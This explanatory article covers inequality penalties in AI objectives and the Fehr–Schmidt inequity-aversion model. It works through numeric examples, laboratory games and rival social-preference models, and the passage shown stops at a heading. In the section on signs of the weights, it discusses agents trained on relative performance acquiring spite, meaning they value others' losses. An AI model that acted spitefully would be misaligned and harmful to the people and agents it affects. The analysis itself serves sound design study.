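# Fairness and Inequity-Averse Terms in AI Objectives

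## What an inequality penalty in an objective is

An inequality penalty is a term in an AI system's objective that lowers the system's score as outcomes become more unequal among the people or artificial agents it affects. Researchers have written such terms for dispatching taxis and for training groups of learning programs. The idea draws heavily on behavioural economics, where "inequity aversion" means a person's willingness to give up some of their own payoff to narrow the gap between themselves and others. How the penalty affects a system's behaviour depends on whose score it is subtracted from, what it compares and how much weight it has.

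### Objectives, rewards and penalties

An AI system's objective is the quantity its designers build or train it to maximize. In reinforcement learning, where a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error, the objective consists of rewards. A reward is a number that measures how good it was to take a certain action in a certain situation. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy, or rule for picking actions, with the largest expected sum of rewards. A utility function is a more general notion that gives every outcome a number for how good it is for somebody, or how strongly somebody prefers it. Designers choose an agent's reward, but they don't choose a person's utility function, so a system meant to act on one has to estimate it.

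A penalty is a term that the designers subtract:

objective = benefit − weight × (amount of the unwanted thing)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a familiar penalty used in training language models. The model earns a reward learned from human preferences, minus a weight times a measure of how far its behaviour has drifted from a reference model's. An inequality penalty has the same form but measures the spread of outcomes instead of drift, and its weight sets how much benefit the system will give up to remove one unit of inequality.

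### Three distributions

Two people could end up with one of three distributions. In distribution A, the first person has 30 and the second has 12. Starting from A, the system can destroy the first person's surplus, which gives distribution B, where each has 12. Or it can transfer 10 from the first person to the second, losing 3 on the way, which gives distribution C, where the first has 20 and the second has 19.

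| | First person | Second person | Total | Gap | Gini coefficient | Total − 0.5 × gap | Total − 2 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 12 | 42 | 18 | 0.21 | 33 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| C | 20 | 19 | 39 | 1 | 0.01 | 38.5 | 37 |

Both B and C reduce inequality, but only C helps anyone. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Going from B to A is a Pareto improvement, so a system that goes from A to B is undoing one. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is the basis of a well-known objection to valuing equality for itself. Going from A to C is not a Pareto improvement, since the first person loses 10, but the second person gains 7.

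The last two columns show the scores under a simple inequality penalty with weights of 0.5 and 2. The system prefers C at either weight. But C may be unavailable, for example if the system can take things away but cannot transfer them. In that case, it keeps A at a weight of 0.5, but at a weight of 2 it chooses B and destroys 18 units that somebody was enjoying. The switch comes at a weight of exactly 1, where A and B both score 24.

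### The Gini coefficient

The gap is a fine measure for two people. For larger groups the best-known measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same and rises as the average gap grows relative to the mean. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, give the formula as

G = (sum of |uᵢ − uⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × mean)

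where n is the number of people and uᵢ is what person i has. The sum runs over every pair in both directions, so each gap enters twice. For A that makes 36 on top and 2 × 4 × 21 = 168 below, which is 18/84, or about 0.21. With two people the formula shrinks to the gap divided by twice the total, and it cannot go above 0.5, the value when one of them has everything.

Multiplying everybody's holdings by the same number doesn't change the Gini coefficient, so 300 and 120 still give 0.21. Adding the same amount to everybody's holdings lowers it, so 40 and 22 give about 0.15. The coefficient also doesn't measure the total amount people hold. B scores 0 and C scores 1/78, so a system that minimised only the Gini coefficient would pick B, the distribution that wastes the most.

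That is why designers usually combine it with a measure of total benefit, which requires a weight. Chen and Hooker point out that the weight is hard to interpret when the two parts come in different units. Suppose the objective is (1 − λ) × total + λ × (1 − G). Going from A to C lowers the total by 3 and G by about 0.2, so C scores higher only if λ is above roughly 0.94. If we count the same money in cents instead of dollars, the total becomes a hundred times larger but G doesn't change, so λ has to be above 0.999 to get the same decision. A designer who reports "we set λ to 0.95" has therefore told the reader very little. Subtracting a multiple of the gap avoids this problem because the gap and the total share a unit, but the designer must still justify the multiple.

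Designers can also write the same concern as a constraint, so that the system maximises the total while keeping inequality under a limit. If the limit is a gap of 5, A is ruled out and C has the highest total of the remaining options. If C is unavailable, the system must choose B, however much B destroys. With a penalty, the system would still choose A at some weights.

### Where the penalty sits

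A participant is an agent that receives one of the outcomes being compared. An allocator decides outcomes for others and receives none itself.

Designers can put the penalty in an agent's own reward. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) studies learning agents that each receive their ordinary reward, minus a penalty for every unit by which others are ahead of them and a separate penalty for every unit by which they are ahead of others. This form goes back to a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. The penalties count only the gaps between the agent and the others, so they ignore gaps among the others. Suppose an agent has 10 and its two neighbours have 30 and 20. It is behind them by 20 and 10, or 30 in total. If the neighbours even out at 25 each, it is behind each by 15, which is still 30 in total. Its reward is unchanged, although the group's Gini coefficient falls from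 0.22 to 0.17.

An allocator's penalty does register that change, because it applies to the whole distribution and has no "me" in it. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, work with a central decision maker of this sort; in their main application it sets prices and sends out taxis, and the participants are the drivers. It ranks outcomes by the platform's own reward together with a fairness measure over the drivers' earnings, and swapping two drivers' earnings changes nothing. (A rule that turns everyone's outcomes into one number like this is a social welfare function.)

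The "mean-minus penalty" is the mean outcome minus a weight times a measure of inequality. If the weight is too large, this score can go down when somebody's outcome goes up, although the paper lists it among the measures that never do. For example, if two people get 12 and 30 in A and 12 each in B, and inequality is measured by the Gini coefficient times the mean, A scores 21 − 4.5 × weight and B scores 12. At any weight above 2, the allocator therefore ranks B over A and counts one person's extra 18 as a loss to society. This limit falls towards 1 as the number of participants grows. The version in the paper's table uses a weight of 1, which is safe.

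Third, an aversion to inequality can come from the preferences of the people the system learns from or serves, without anyone writing a penalty. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, mention one design where this could happen, the assistance game, in which an AI agent starts out uncertain about a human's utility function and learns it through interaction. Suppose the second person in the example dislikes being behind and loses 2 units of utility for every unit of the gap, while the first person cares only about their own money. A system that adds the two utilities gets 30 + (12 − 36) = 6 for A, 24 for B and 20 + (19 − 2) = 37 for C. These match the scores in the last column of the table, where the designers added the penalty deliberately.

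So an observer could not tell from the behaviour alone which of the two systems was running. The systems behave differently once people's preferences change. If the second person stops minding the gap, the learned penalty disappears and the designed one stays. Designers also risk counting the same gap twice if they add their own penalty to utilities that already contain one.

### What the penalty compares

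The numbers 30 and 12 could be money, reward points, welfare or something else, and the choice can change which option is better. Suppose they are money, and the first person has to spend 18 on medicine to be as well off as the second. After the medicine, A leaves them with 12 each, so their welfare is equal. C leaves the first person with 2 and the second with 19. A system that penalises gaps in money would still make this transfer, taking from a sick person and creating a welfare gap of 17. Chen and Hooker leave the choice to the application. Their "utility" may be profit, negative cost or some other benefit, and in their medical triage example it is quality-adjusted life years.

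Heitzig and Potham compare people's power, which is roughly the number of goals a person is able to attain. They measure it on a logarithmic scale, so somebody who can be sure of attaining any one of 8 goals has 3 bits of power, and somebody with 2 such goals has 1 bit. One of their axioms requires the aggregate to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. If a transfer leaves both of these people with 4 goals, or 2 bits each, the total stays at 4 bits, but the total number of goals falls from 10 to 8. Whether the transfer wasted anything therefore depends on the scale, which the designers chose. One advantage of comparing power is that the system needs information only about what people would be able to get, not about what they currently want.

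Inequality can be measured before or after chance decides the outcome. If a fair coin decides who gets 30 and who gets 12, each person expects 21, but after the toss the gap is 18, as before. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies its welfare function to expected returns, and argues that averaging the welfare of realised returns cannot guarantee fairness. That seems too strong, because the two formulas measure different things and the loser of the toss might well prefer the one that counts the gap. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which scores generative AI tools by how well they serve a varied population, uses realised outcomes.

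Tu and colleagues judge fairness by expected outcomes. In one experiment, they ran the same learned taxi policy under two rules for choosing which drivers would carry out each action. One rule picked drivers at random, and the other followed a fixed order that always started with the same drivers. The mean reward could be similar under both rules, but the fairness score was clearly lower under the fixed order. Random picking removes systematic favouritism, though two drivers may still earn different amounts on a given night.

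Timing also matters within a single run. Two agents that take turns collecting one unit of reward are unequal at every step but nearly equal over any long stretch. The agents in *Fairness over Equality* therefore compare running totals, in which older rewards gradually count for less, instead of current rewards.

### Two games

Much of the evidence on how people weigh inequality comes from two laboratory games. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it, if any, to give to a second player, who has no say in the decision.

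In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get their suggested shares. Otherwise, both get nothing.

The dictator is a participant, not an allocator in the sense used here, because every unit given away reduces the dictator's own share. A responder who rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to eliminate a gap of 6. That resembles the move from A to B, except that the person who was behind also loses.

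### Two subjects that share the vocabulary

In machine learning, "fairness" often means that a classifier treats groups alike. Equalized odds, as Chen and Hooker define it, requires a minority and a majority to have the same selection rate among their qualified members and the same selection rate among their unqualified members. Accuracy parity requires the same rate of correct decisions in both groups. An inequality penalty compares individuals' outcomes rather than group rates. A lender who approves 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 20 per cent of the unqualified ones in each group satisfies equalized odds, but a fifth of the qualified applicants still get no loan.

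Envy-freeness comes from the theory of fair division, the study of how to split goods among people with a claim to them. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another's share to their own. Each person judges all the shares by their own tastes, so the criterion needs no common scale and doesn't measure the size of a gap. If the shares are money, A fails the test, and C also fails, by a single unit. Suppose instead that the first person gets a piano priced at 30, the second gets a bicycle priced at 12, and neither can resell what they get. If the pianist has no use for a bicycle and the cyclist has no use for a piano, the division is envy-free, but a penalty on differences in market value still applies to the gap of 18.

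## The Fehr–Schmidt model of inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt (1999) built their model in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* to explain why people seem fair in some laboratory experiments and selfish in others.

### The puzzle

In the ultimatum game, a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer next to nothing. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, however, 71 per cent of 875 offers gave the responder between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, and only about 4 per cent gave less than a fifth. Responders often rejected low offers. The pattern held even in an Indonesian experiment where the sum at stake was worth three months' income.

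Competition among proposers produces a very different result. In 1991 Alvin Roth and colleagues ran a market version in which nine proposers made simultaneous offers and one responder could accept or reject the highest. In all four countries where they ran it, the responder was getting almost the whole sum after five or six rounds.

Experiments on cooperation show a similar contrast. In a public good game, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to pay into a common pot. Every member then receives a return on each unit in the pot. The group earns most if everybody pays in everything, but each member earns most by free riding, or paying in nothing and collecting the returns on what the others pay in. Across twelve sets of results covering 1,042 people, 73 per cent paid in nothing in the last round.

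Fehr and Simon Gächter then let people spend money to reduce each other's earnings after seeing how much each person had contributed. With this option, about 80 per cent contributed everything in the last round, although most of the same people had contributed little or nothing without it. A selfish person would never pay to punish anyone in the last round, so on the usual economic assumptions the option should have made no difference.

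Fehr and Schmidt still assume that people are rational, but not that they are all selfish. In their model, some people care only about their own money, and others also dislike unequal outcomes. Which type determines the result depends on the rules of the game.

### The utility function

For two people, the utility of person i is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where xᵢ is the person's own payoff and xⱼ is the other's. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time, because nobody is both behind and ahead of the same person. Alpha, the envy weight, applies when i is behind, and beta, the guilt weight, applies when i is ahead. In distribution A (30 and 12), a second person with an alpha of 0.5 has a utility of 12 − 9 = 3. A first person with a beta of 0.25 has 30 − 4.5 = 25.5.

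With n people, i compares their own payoff with everybody else's, one at a time, and averages the results:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) × (sum of max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) over all others) − βᵢ/(n − 1) × (sum of max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0) over all others)

The agent from the earlier example, which has 10 while its neighbours have 30 and 20, is behind by 15 on average, so an alpha of 0.5 lowers its utility by 7.5. Fehr and Schmidt divide by n − 1 so that inequality doesn't automatically matter more in larger groups.

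The formula treats equal payoffs as the fair outcome and every other player as a relevant comparison. These assumptions are reasonable in a laboratory, where strangers arrive as equals and get their roles at random. Fehr and Schmidt don't claim that the assumptions hold elsewhere. They cite interviews by Truman Bewley in which workers at non-union firms compared their pay only with that of colleagues at the same firm.

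### The restrictions on alpha and beta

Fehr and Schmidt assume that alpha is at least as large as beta, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Their main evidence is a 1989 study in which George Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Max Bazerman asked people to rank outcomes for themselves and one other person. People ranked an outcome much lower if the other person got more than they did. Many also disliked getting more than the other person, but less strongly. Later estimates give the assumption less support. In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) found that being behind mattered more in only about 40 per cent of 140 pairs of estimates.

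Fehr and Schmidt also require beta to be at least 0, which leaves out people who enjoy being ahead. They believe such people exist, but in the games they study, someone with a negative beta behaves almost exactly like someone with a beta of 0, so including them would change little.

Beta must also be below 1. Someone with a beta of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible. They put no upper limit on alpha, because some responders reject offers close to an equal split and only a large alpha can account for that.

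These restrictions are claims about people, so a designer who copies the formula into an agent's reward can choose weights that violate all of them.

### Dictators and responders

Suppose a dictator has 1 unit of money and gives away a share s of up to one half. The dictator keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s, so

U = 1 − s − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

Each unit given away costs the dictator 1 and closes the gap by 2, so it changes the dictator's utility by 2β − 1. If β is above 1/2, this change is positive, and the dictator keeps giving until the shares are equal. Giving more would cost money and leave the dictator with the smaller share. If β is below 1/2, the dictator keeps everything.

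The threshold is 1/2 only because no money is lost in the transfer. In the running example, the first person can move from A (30 and 12) to C (20 and 19) by giving up 10, which narrows the gap by 17. The move is worth making only if beta is above 10/17, or about 0.59.

In a 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, about 20 per cent of dictators gave nothing and 20 per cent gave half, but the other 60 per cent gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt admit that the data clearly refute their model's prediction that dictators give either nothing or half. They attribute the failure to the model being linear. If the discomfort of being ahead grows faster than the gap does, the first units given away relieve the most discomfort, and the dictator may stop partway. With a penalty of half the squared gap, for example, the dictator gives a quarter. Fehr and Schmidt kept the linear version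 because it is easier to work with, and they argue that a curved one would not change their main results for the other games.

In the ultimatum game, a responder who accepts a share s below one half gets s but is behind by 1 − 2s. Rejecting is worth 0, with no gap. Accepting is better if

s − α(1 − 2s) > 0, which means s > α/(1 + 2α)

The responder rejects any share below this threshold, which is 1/3 when alpha is 1 and 4/9 when alpha is 4. So a responder with an alpha of 1 rejects 3 out of 10, because accepting would be worth 3 − 4 = −1, but accepts 4 out of 10, which is worth 4 − 2 = 2. The threshold approaches one half as alpha grows but never reaches it. Responders accept any offer of half or more, whatever their weights, because rejecting it would mean losing their whole share just to remove a gap in their own favour.

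A proposer with a beta above 1/2 offers half, as in the dictator game. A proposer with a lower beta wants to keep as much as possible but has to worry about rejection. A selfish player may therefore offer a generous share in the ultimatum game and then give nothing as a dictator, so playing both games reveals more about a person than playing either one alone.

### The 1999 calibration

To apply the model to other games, Fehr and Schmidt needed to know how common the different weights are. They chose numbers that roughly fit the offers and rejections in ultimatum experiments.

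| Alpha | Share of people | Smallest share they accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 |

| Beta | Share of people | Best offer as proposer | Gift as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 30% | 4/9 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The offers follow from the first table. If a selfish proposer doesn't know the responder's alpha, an offer of 1/4 has a 60 per cent chance of being accepted and earns 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45 on average. An offer of 1/3 has a 90 per cent chance and earns 0.6. An offer of 4/9 is always accepted but earns 0.56. So even a selfish proposer does best by offering a third. A proposer with a beta of 0.25 feels just enough guilt about the larger gap to make 4/9 the better offer.

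Fehr and Schmidt picked these numbers to match behavior in the ultimatum game, so that match is not evidence for the model. The test is whether the same numbers also match behavior in the market and public good games.

### Why competition makes people look selfish

In the market game with many proposers, the model predicts that at least two of them will offer the responder everything, whatever their alphas and betas. This holds even when proposers hate being behind, because their envy pushes them to bid higher.

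Suppose two proposers and one responder have 1 unit to divide, and each proposer has an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.6. One proposer expects the other to offer 0.8. If she offers less, she gets nothing and is behind the responder by 0.8 and behind her rival by 0.2, so her utility is 0 − ½ × (0.8 + 0.2) = −0.5. If she offers slightly more than 0.8, she keeps about 0.2. She is then behind the responder by about 0.6 and ahead of her rival by about 0.2, so her utility is about 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.06 = −0.16. She therefore outbids her rival. The same reasoning applies to the rival, and it holds at every offer below 1.

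A proposer competing with other proposers can't prevent inequality by making a low offer, because somebody else will win and the responder will accept. Competing responders similarly achieve nothing by rejecting a low offer if at least one of the others doesn't mind being behind (has an alpha of 0) and will take anything. Among five responders drawn from the calibrated population, the chance that at least one has an alpha of 0 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. In an experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues, 71 per cent of the responders were willing to accept an offer of zero by the last round.

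Fehr and Schmidt suggest a small change to the rules that would make the proposers' preferences matter again. The winning proposer may withdraw the offer after the responder accepts it, which leaves everybody with nothing. A proposer with a high alpha might do this after winning with a very high offer. The responder might therefore prefer an equal split to a higher offer that could be withdrawn, and the proposers would have less reason to outbid each other. Labour markets are somewhat similar, since a worker who accepts a low wage can still put in little effort. In experiments where workers choose their effort after accepting a wage, firms offer well above the minimum even though workers compete for the job.

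So selfish behaviour in a competitive market tells us very little about the weights of the people in it.

### How a few punishers can sustain cooperation

In the public good game, each unit in the pot pays r to every member, where r is between 1/n and 1. A member who contributes 1 unit gets r back, so she loses 1 − r. Her payoff also falls by 1 relative to everyone else's. If she was ahead of all of them, this reduces her guilt by β, and otherwise it helps her less. So if r + β is less than 1, she does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

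Members with higher betas would like to contribute if the others do too, but not if free riders take advantage of them. Fehr and Schmidt show that if k members have r + β below 1, and k/(n − 1) is greater than r/2, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody contributes. (An equilibrium is a set of choices that nobody can improve on by changing only their own.) In a typical experiment with four people and an r of 0.5, one such member is enough, because 1/3 is more than 1/4. Only 0.4⁴ of randomly drawn groups, or under 3 per cent, would have no such member, so the model predicts almost universal free riding. This overstates free riding, since 27 per cent of people still contributed something in the last round, but it is correct for the majority.

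Now suppose that members can punish. Taking 1 unit away from somebody costs the punisher c, which was about 0.2 in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, with four people and an r of 0.4. Say that three members contribute and one free rides, and that only one of the contributors, the "enforcer", cares about inequality. Each unit of punishment costs her 0.2 and has two effects on her envy:

- It narrows the free rider's lead over her by 0.8.
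- It puts her 0.2 behind each of the two contributors who don't punish, or 0.4 in total.

Her envy falls by α × (0.8 − 0.4)/3, which exceeds the cost of 0.2 if her α is above 1.5. She must also be willing to contribute, which requires r + β to be at least 1 and so a β of at least 0.6.

The enforcer punishes until the free rider is no better off than she is. If the free rider held back 10 units, this takes 12.5 units of punishment and costs her 2.5. Holding back 10 units earned the free rider only 6, so the punishment exceeds the gain. Selfish members who expect this contribute from the start, and the enforcer never has to punish anyone.

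If there are m enforcers, each of them needs r + β to be at least 1 and

c < α / [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (m − 1)(α + β)]

This condition gets easier to satisfy as m grows, because the enforcers share the work. In the same experiment, two enforcers, each with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.6, are enough.

A high alpha therefore discourages contributions in the game without punishment, because people with a high alpha strongly dislike being exploited, but encourages them in the game with punishment, because it makes those people's threats to punish believable.

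To estimate how often groups would contain enough enforcers, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that everybody with an alpha of 1 or 4 also has a beta of 0.6. On that assumption, 61 per cent of randomly drawn groups of four meet the conditions. Fehr and Schmidt call this roughly consistent with the 80 per cent of people who contributed everything.

This success is weaker than it looks. Even in those groups there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes, and Fehr and Schmidt dismiss it on the ground that full contribution is the natural thing for people to settle on. More seriously, a beta of 0.6 is exactly the minimum that the conditions require when r is 0.4. An equal split in the ultimatum game shows only that beta is above 0.5. Had they chosen 0.55, the model would have fitted the ultimatum offers equally well, but nobody would have qualified as an enforcer. (The economists Ken Binmore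 and Avner Shaked later criticised how Fehr and Schmidt chose and used their numbers.)

### Two rival models

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC*, proposed a similar model in which people care about their own payoff and their relative standing. In place of separate comparisons with each person, they use a person's share of the total:

Uᵢ = Uᵢ(xᵢ, σᵢ), where σᵢ = xᵢ / (x₁ + … + xₙ)

For a given share, more money never lowers utility. For a given amount of money, utility is highest when the share is exactly 1/n. The formula doesn't specify the exact shape of the function, so it has no fixed alpha or beta.

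This model can't explain whom people punish. A contributor who earns less than the average can raise her share by taking money from anybody, so she should be as willing to punish another contributor as a free rider. But in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, people overwhelmingly punished the free riders.

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, disagreed with both models. They found that their subjects cared more about raising everybody's payoffs, especially those of the people with the least, than about reducing differences. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, give the basic version of their formula as

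Uᵢ = (1 − γ)xᵢ + γ[δ × (lowest payoff) + (1 − δ) × (total payoff)]

Gamma is the weight on other people's interests as opposed to one's own. Delta divides that weight between the worst-off person and the total. Somebody with these preferences is glad when another person gains, even a richer one. The teaching text *Distribution* translates this into Fehr and Schmidt's terms for two people: a person who is behind and puts a weight of σ on the other's payoff, and 1 − σ on their own, has an alpha of −σ. (This σ is a weight and has nothing to do with the share in Bolton and Ockenfels's formula.)

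On its own, this formula can't explain why people reject low offers, because a rejection lowers both the total and the responder's own payoff. So Charness and Rabin added reciprocity. Each person gets a demerit score ρ between 0 and 1, which rises as their behaviour falls short of a shared standard of decency. For two people, the full formula is

Uᵢ = (1 − γ)xᵢ + γ[δ × min(xᵢ, xⱼ + dρⱼ) + (1 − δ)(xᵢ + max(1 − kρⱼ, 0) × xⱼ) − fρⱼxⱼ]

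Large values of d and k mean that i stops caring about somebody who has behaved badly, and a large f means that i wants to hurt them. But Fehr and Schmidt complain that the full model has so many free parameters that it would be very hard to test.

There is good evidence that intentions matter, though. In a 1995 experiment by Sally Blount, some responders rejected unequal offers made by a random device, but responders demanded significantly more when the proposer had chosen the offer. Fehr and Schmidt accept that their alpha may partly reflect anger at unkind intentions. If so, an alpha estimated from deliberate offers will overstate how much the same person minds inequality that nobody chose.

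A choice among three distributions separates the models. The person choosing is the third one in each row.

| First person | Second person | Chooser | Total | Chosen under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 575 | 575 | 575 | 1,725 | Fehr–Schmidt |
| 900 | 300 | 600 | 1,800 | Bolton–Ockenfels |
| 750 | 600 | 575 | 1,925 | Charness–Rabin |

A Bolton–Ockenfels chooser takes the 600, because it is the highest payoff available to them and exactly a third of the total. A Fehr–Schmidt chooser dislikes being 300 behind one person and 300 ahead of the other, and prefers equality to the 600 if alpha and beta add up to more than 1/6. They also prefer equality to the last row, which puts them behind both of the others for no extra money. But a Charness–Rabin chooser prefers the last row to equality, because the lowest payoff is the same and the total is higher. They also prefer the last row to the 600 unless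 gamma is very small.

Charness and Rabin ran this experiment with only the first two rows, and 54 per cent of the choosers picked equality, which counts against Bolton and Ockenfels's model. The other 46 per cent's choices don't support it, because a purely selfish person would also have taken the 600.

The results of a simpler choice contradicted Fehr and Schmidt's model. People got 400 either way and chose whether somebody else got 400 or 750. Anybody with an alpha above 0 should choose equality, but 69 per cent gave the 750. Some of them may not have cared either way, since the gift was free. When it cost the giver 25, the share fell to 49 per cent, still far more than the model allows. But in a questionnaire that raised the other person's amount to 2,000, at no cost to the giver, 62 per cent preferred 400 each. Somebody who would give the 750 but not the 2,000 fits neither Fehr and Schmidt's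 formula nor Charness and Rabin's basic one, because in both of them a person who is behind either always welcomes another's gain or never does.

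## How the signs and sizes of the weights change behaviour

In Fehr and Schmidt's two-person formula, an agent's attitude to the other's gain depends on alpha while it is behind and on beta while it is ahead. Collecting the terms in each payoff shows how strong that attitude is and how much of its own payoff the agent would give up to help or harm the other.

### The weights on each payoff

Only the guilt penalty applies to an agent that is ahead, so

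U = own − β × (own − other) = (1 − β) × own + β × other

Only the envy penalty applies to an agent that is behind, so

U = own − α × (other − own) = (1 + α) × own − α × other

The weights on a person's own payoff and on the other's add up to 1 whether the person is ahead or behind. With an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 0.25, someone who is ahead values each unit of their own payoff at 0.75 and each unit of the other's at 0.25. If they fall behind, the weights become 1.5 and −0.5.

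That minus sign is awkward for something called a fairness term. Whenever alpha is positive, an agent that is behind counts the other's gain as a loss, even if the gain costs nobody anything. Suppose the first person in distribution A, who has 30 to the second person's 12, finds another 10. With an alpha of 0.5, the second person loses 5 units of utility and would need about 3.3 more of their own to make up for it. (An allocator that adds up people's utilities takes over this negative weight too.)

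In a group of n, the agent puts a weight of −α/(n − 1) on the payoff of each person ahead of it and β/(n − 1) on the payoff of each person behind it. The weight on its own payoff is whatever makes all the weights sum to 1. For example, if α is 0.5 and an agent in a group of three has 10 while its neighbours have 30 and 20, it puts a weight of 1.5 on its own payoff and −0.25 on each neighbour's.

Other papers write these weights differently. Charness and Rabin use ρ for the weight on the other person's payoff when ahead and σ for the weight when behind, so their ρ is beta and their σ is minus alpha. Nunnari and Pozzi point to two papers that use alpha and beta for the weights on the other person's payoff, so an inequity-averse person has a negative alpha. In those papers, an alpha of −0.3 means resentment of the richer person, whereas in most others it means goodwill. The safest check is to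 work out how the poorer person's utility changes when the richer person gains a unit.

### Spite and the other combinations of signs

A designer can make either weight positive or negative. The first person in the running example is never behind, so only β affects how they value the options. For them, A is worth 30 − 18β, B is worth 12 and C is worth 20 − β. For the second person, who is never ahead, A is worth 12 − 18α, B is worth 12 and C is worth 19 − α. The names in the table mostly follow Nunnari and Pozzi.

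| Type | Alpha | Beta | Richer person picks | Poorer person picks | Poorer person picks if C is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 0 | 0 | A | C | A or B |
| Inequity aversion | + | + | A, or C if beta is above 0.59 | C, or B if alpha is above 7 | B |
| Spite, both ahead and behind | + | − | A | C, or B if alpha is above 7 | B |
| Concern for the total | − | + | A, or C if beta is above 0.59 | C, or A if alpha is below −0.41 | A |
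| Inequality seeking | − | − | A | C, or A if alpha is below −0.41 | A |

"Concern for the total" is a loose name. An agent that cared only about the total would have an alpha of −0.5 and a beta of 0.5, which weights both payoffs equally whether the agent is ahead or behind, and it would always pick A. Somebody in that row with a beta of 0.7 picks C when richer, although C has the smaller total. Charness and Rabin's "social-welfare preferences" are the part of the row where the agent cares more about the other person when that person is behind. Kerschbamer (2015), in *The Geometry of Distributional Preferences and a Non-Parametric Identification Approach*, derives a taxonomy of two-person types from a small set of assumptions about preferences, without assuming a formula like this one.

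Spite here means placing negative value on another's gain for its own sake, at least under some conditions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* uses a similar definition, which covers general ill will, vengefulness and hostility towards a particular group, but excludes agents that punish only for instrumental reasons, such as deterring future violations. *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005) defines spite more narrowly, as valuing others' payoffs negatively regardless of what anyone has or how anyone behaved. Only the third row of the table fits this narrower definition.

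On the wider definition, an inequity-averse agent looks spiteful while it is behind. Subtracting α times the gap is then the same arithmetic as valuing the other's payoff at −α, so the agent's choices can't reveal whether it wants the other to lose or only wants a smaller gap. The two motives lead to different choices only once the gap has closed. An inequity-averse agent then has no reason to keep lowering the other's payoff, but an agent with a negative β wants to get further ahead.

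A designer can produce the pattern in the third row without meaning to. Suppose two agents compete, and each one's reward is its own score minus half of its opponent's. Doubling that reward doesn't change which outcomes an agent prefers, and it gives weights of 2 and −1, or an alpha of 1 and a beta of −1. If the reward is the difference between the scores, no finite alpha and beta can match it. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that selecting agents by relative performance could favour spite, and suggests selecting them by absolute performance where possible. It acknowledges that it is much less certain whether a trained system would then keep spite as a goal of its own.

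### The price of destroying and the price of giving

Suppose an agent that is behind can pay c to destroy d of the other's payoff. Its utility falls by (1 + α)c and rises by αd, so it pays if

c/d < α/(1 + α)

With an alpha of 0.5, the agent will give up as much as a third of a unit to destroy one unit of a richer party's payoff. With an alpha of 1 it will give up as much as half a unit, and with an alpha of 4 as much as four fifths. Fehr and Schmidt illustrate the last case with a person who gives up $1 to cost a richer person $1.25. The limit stays below 1 for any alpha, because giving up a dollar to destroy a dollar leaves the gap unchanged.

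Now suppose an agent that is ahead can pay c to give the other d. It loses (1 − β)c and gains βd, so if beta is below 1 it pays when

c/d < β/(1 − β)

With a beta of 0.25, the agent will give up one unit only if the other person gains at least three. At 0.5 it is indifferent about handing over a dollar, and at 0.6 it will give up as much as 1.5 units for the other to gain one. Going from A to C, the first person loses 10 and the second gains 7, a loss of about 1.43 per unit gained, so the threshold is again a beta of 10/17.

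Both conditions hold only until the gap closes, because the other pair of weights then applies. Destruction narrows the gap by d − c, and giving narrows it by c + d. Suppose the second person in A can destroy one unit of the other person's payoff by giving up a quarter of a unit. If their alpha is above 1/3, they continue until they have given up 6 and destroyed 24, which leaves both people with 6 and reduces the total from 42 to 12. An inequity-averse person stops there. A person with a beta of −0.5 would give up as much as a third of a unit for each unit destroyed even when nobody is ahead of them, so they give up another 1.5 to destroy the other person's remaining 6.

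When alpha is negative, being behind raises utility instead of lowering it. Half of Charness and Rabin's subjects gave up 25 to raise someone else's payoff to 750, which left them 375 behind. This formula fits their choice only if their alpha is below −1/15, so fairly mild goodwill is enough to explain it.

Because alpha is divided by n − 1, reducing any one person's payoff becomes less attractive as the group grows. The agent with 10 whose neighbours have 30 and 20 puts a weight of 1.5 on its own payoff and −0.25 on each neighbour's, so it would give up at most a sixth of a unit to destroy one unit of a neighbour's payoff. That limit would be twice as high if the neighbour were the only other person.

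### When the agent burns its own payoff

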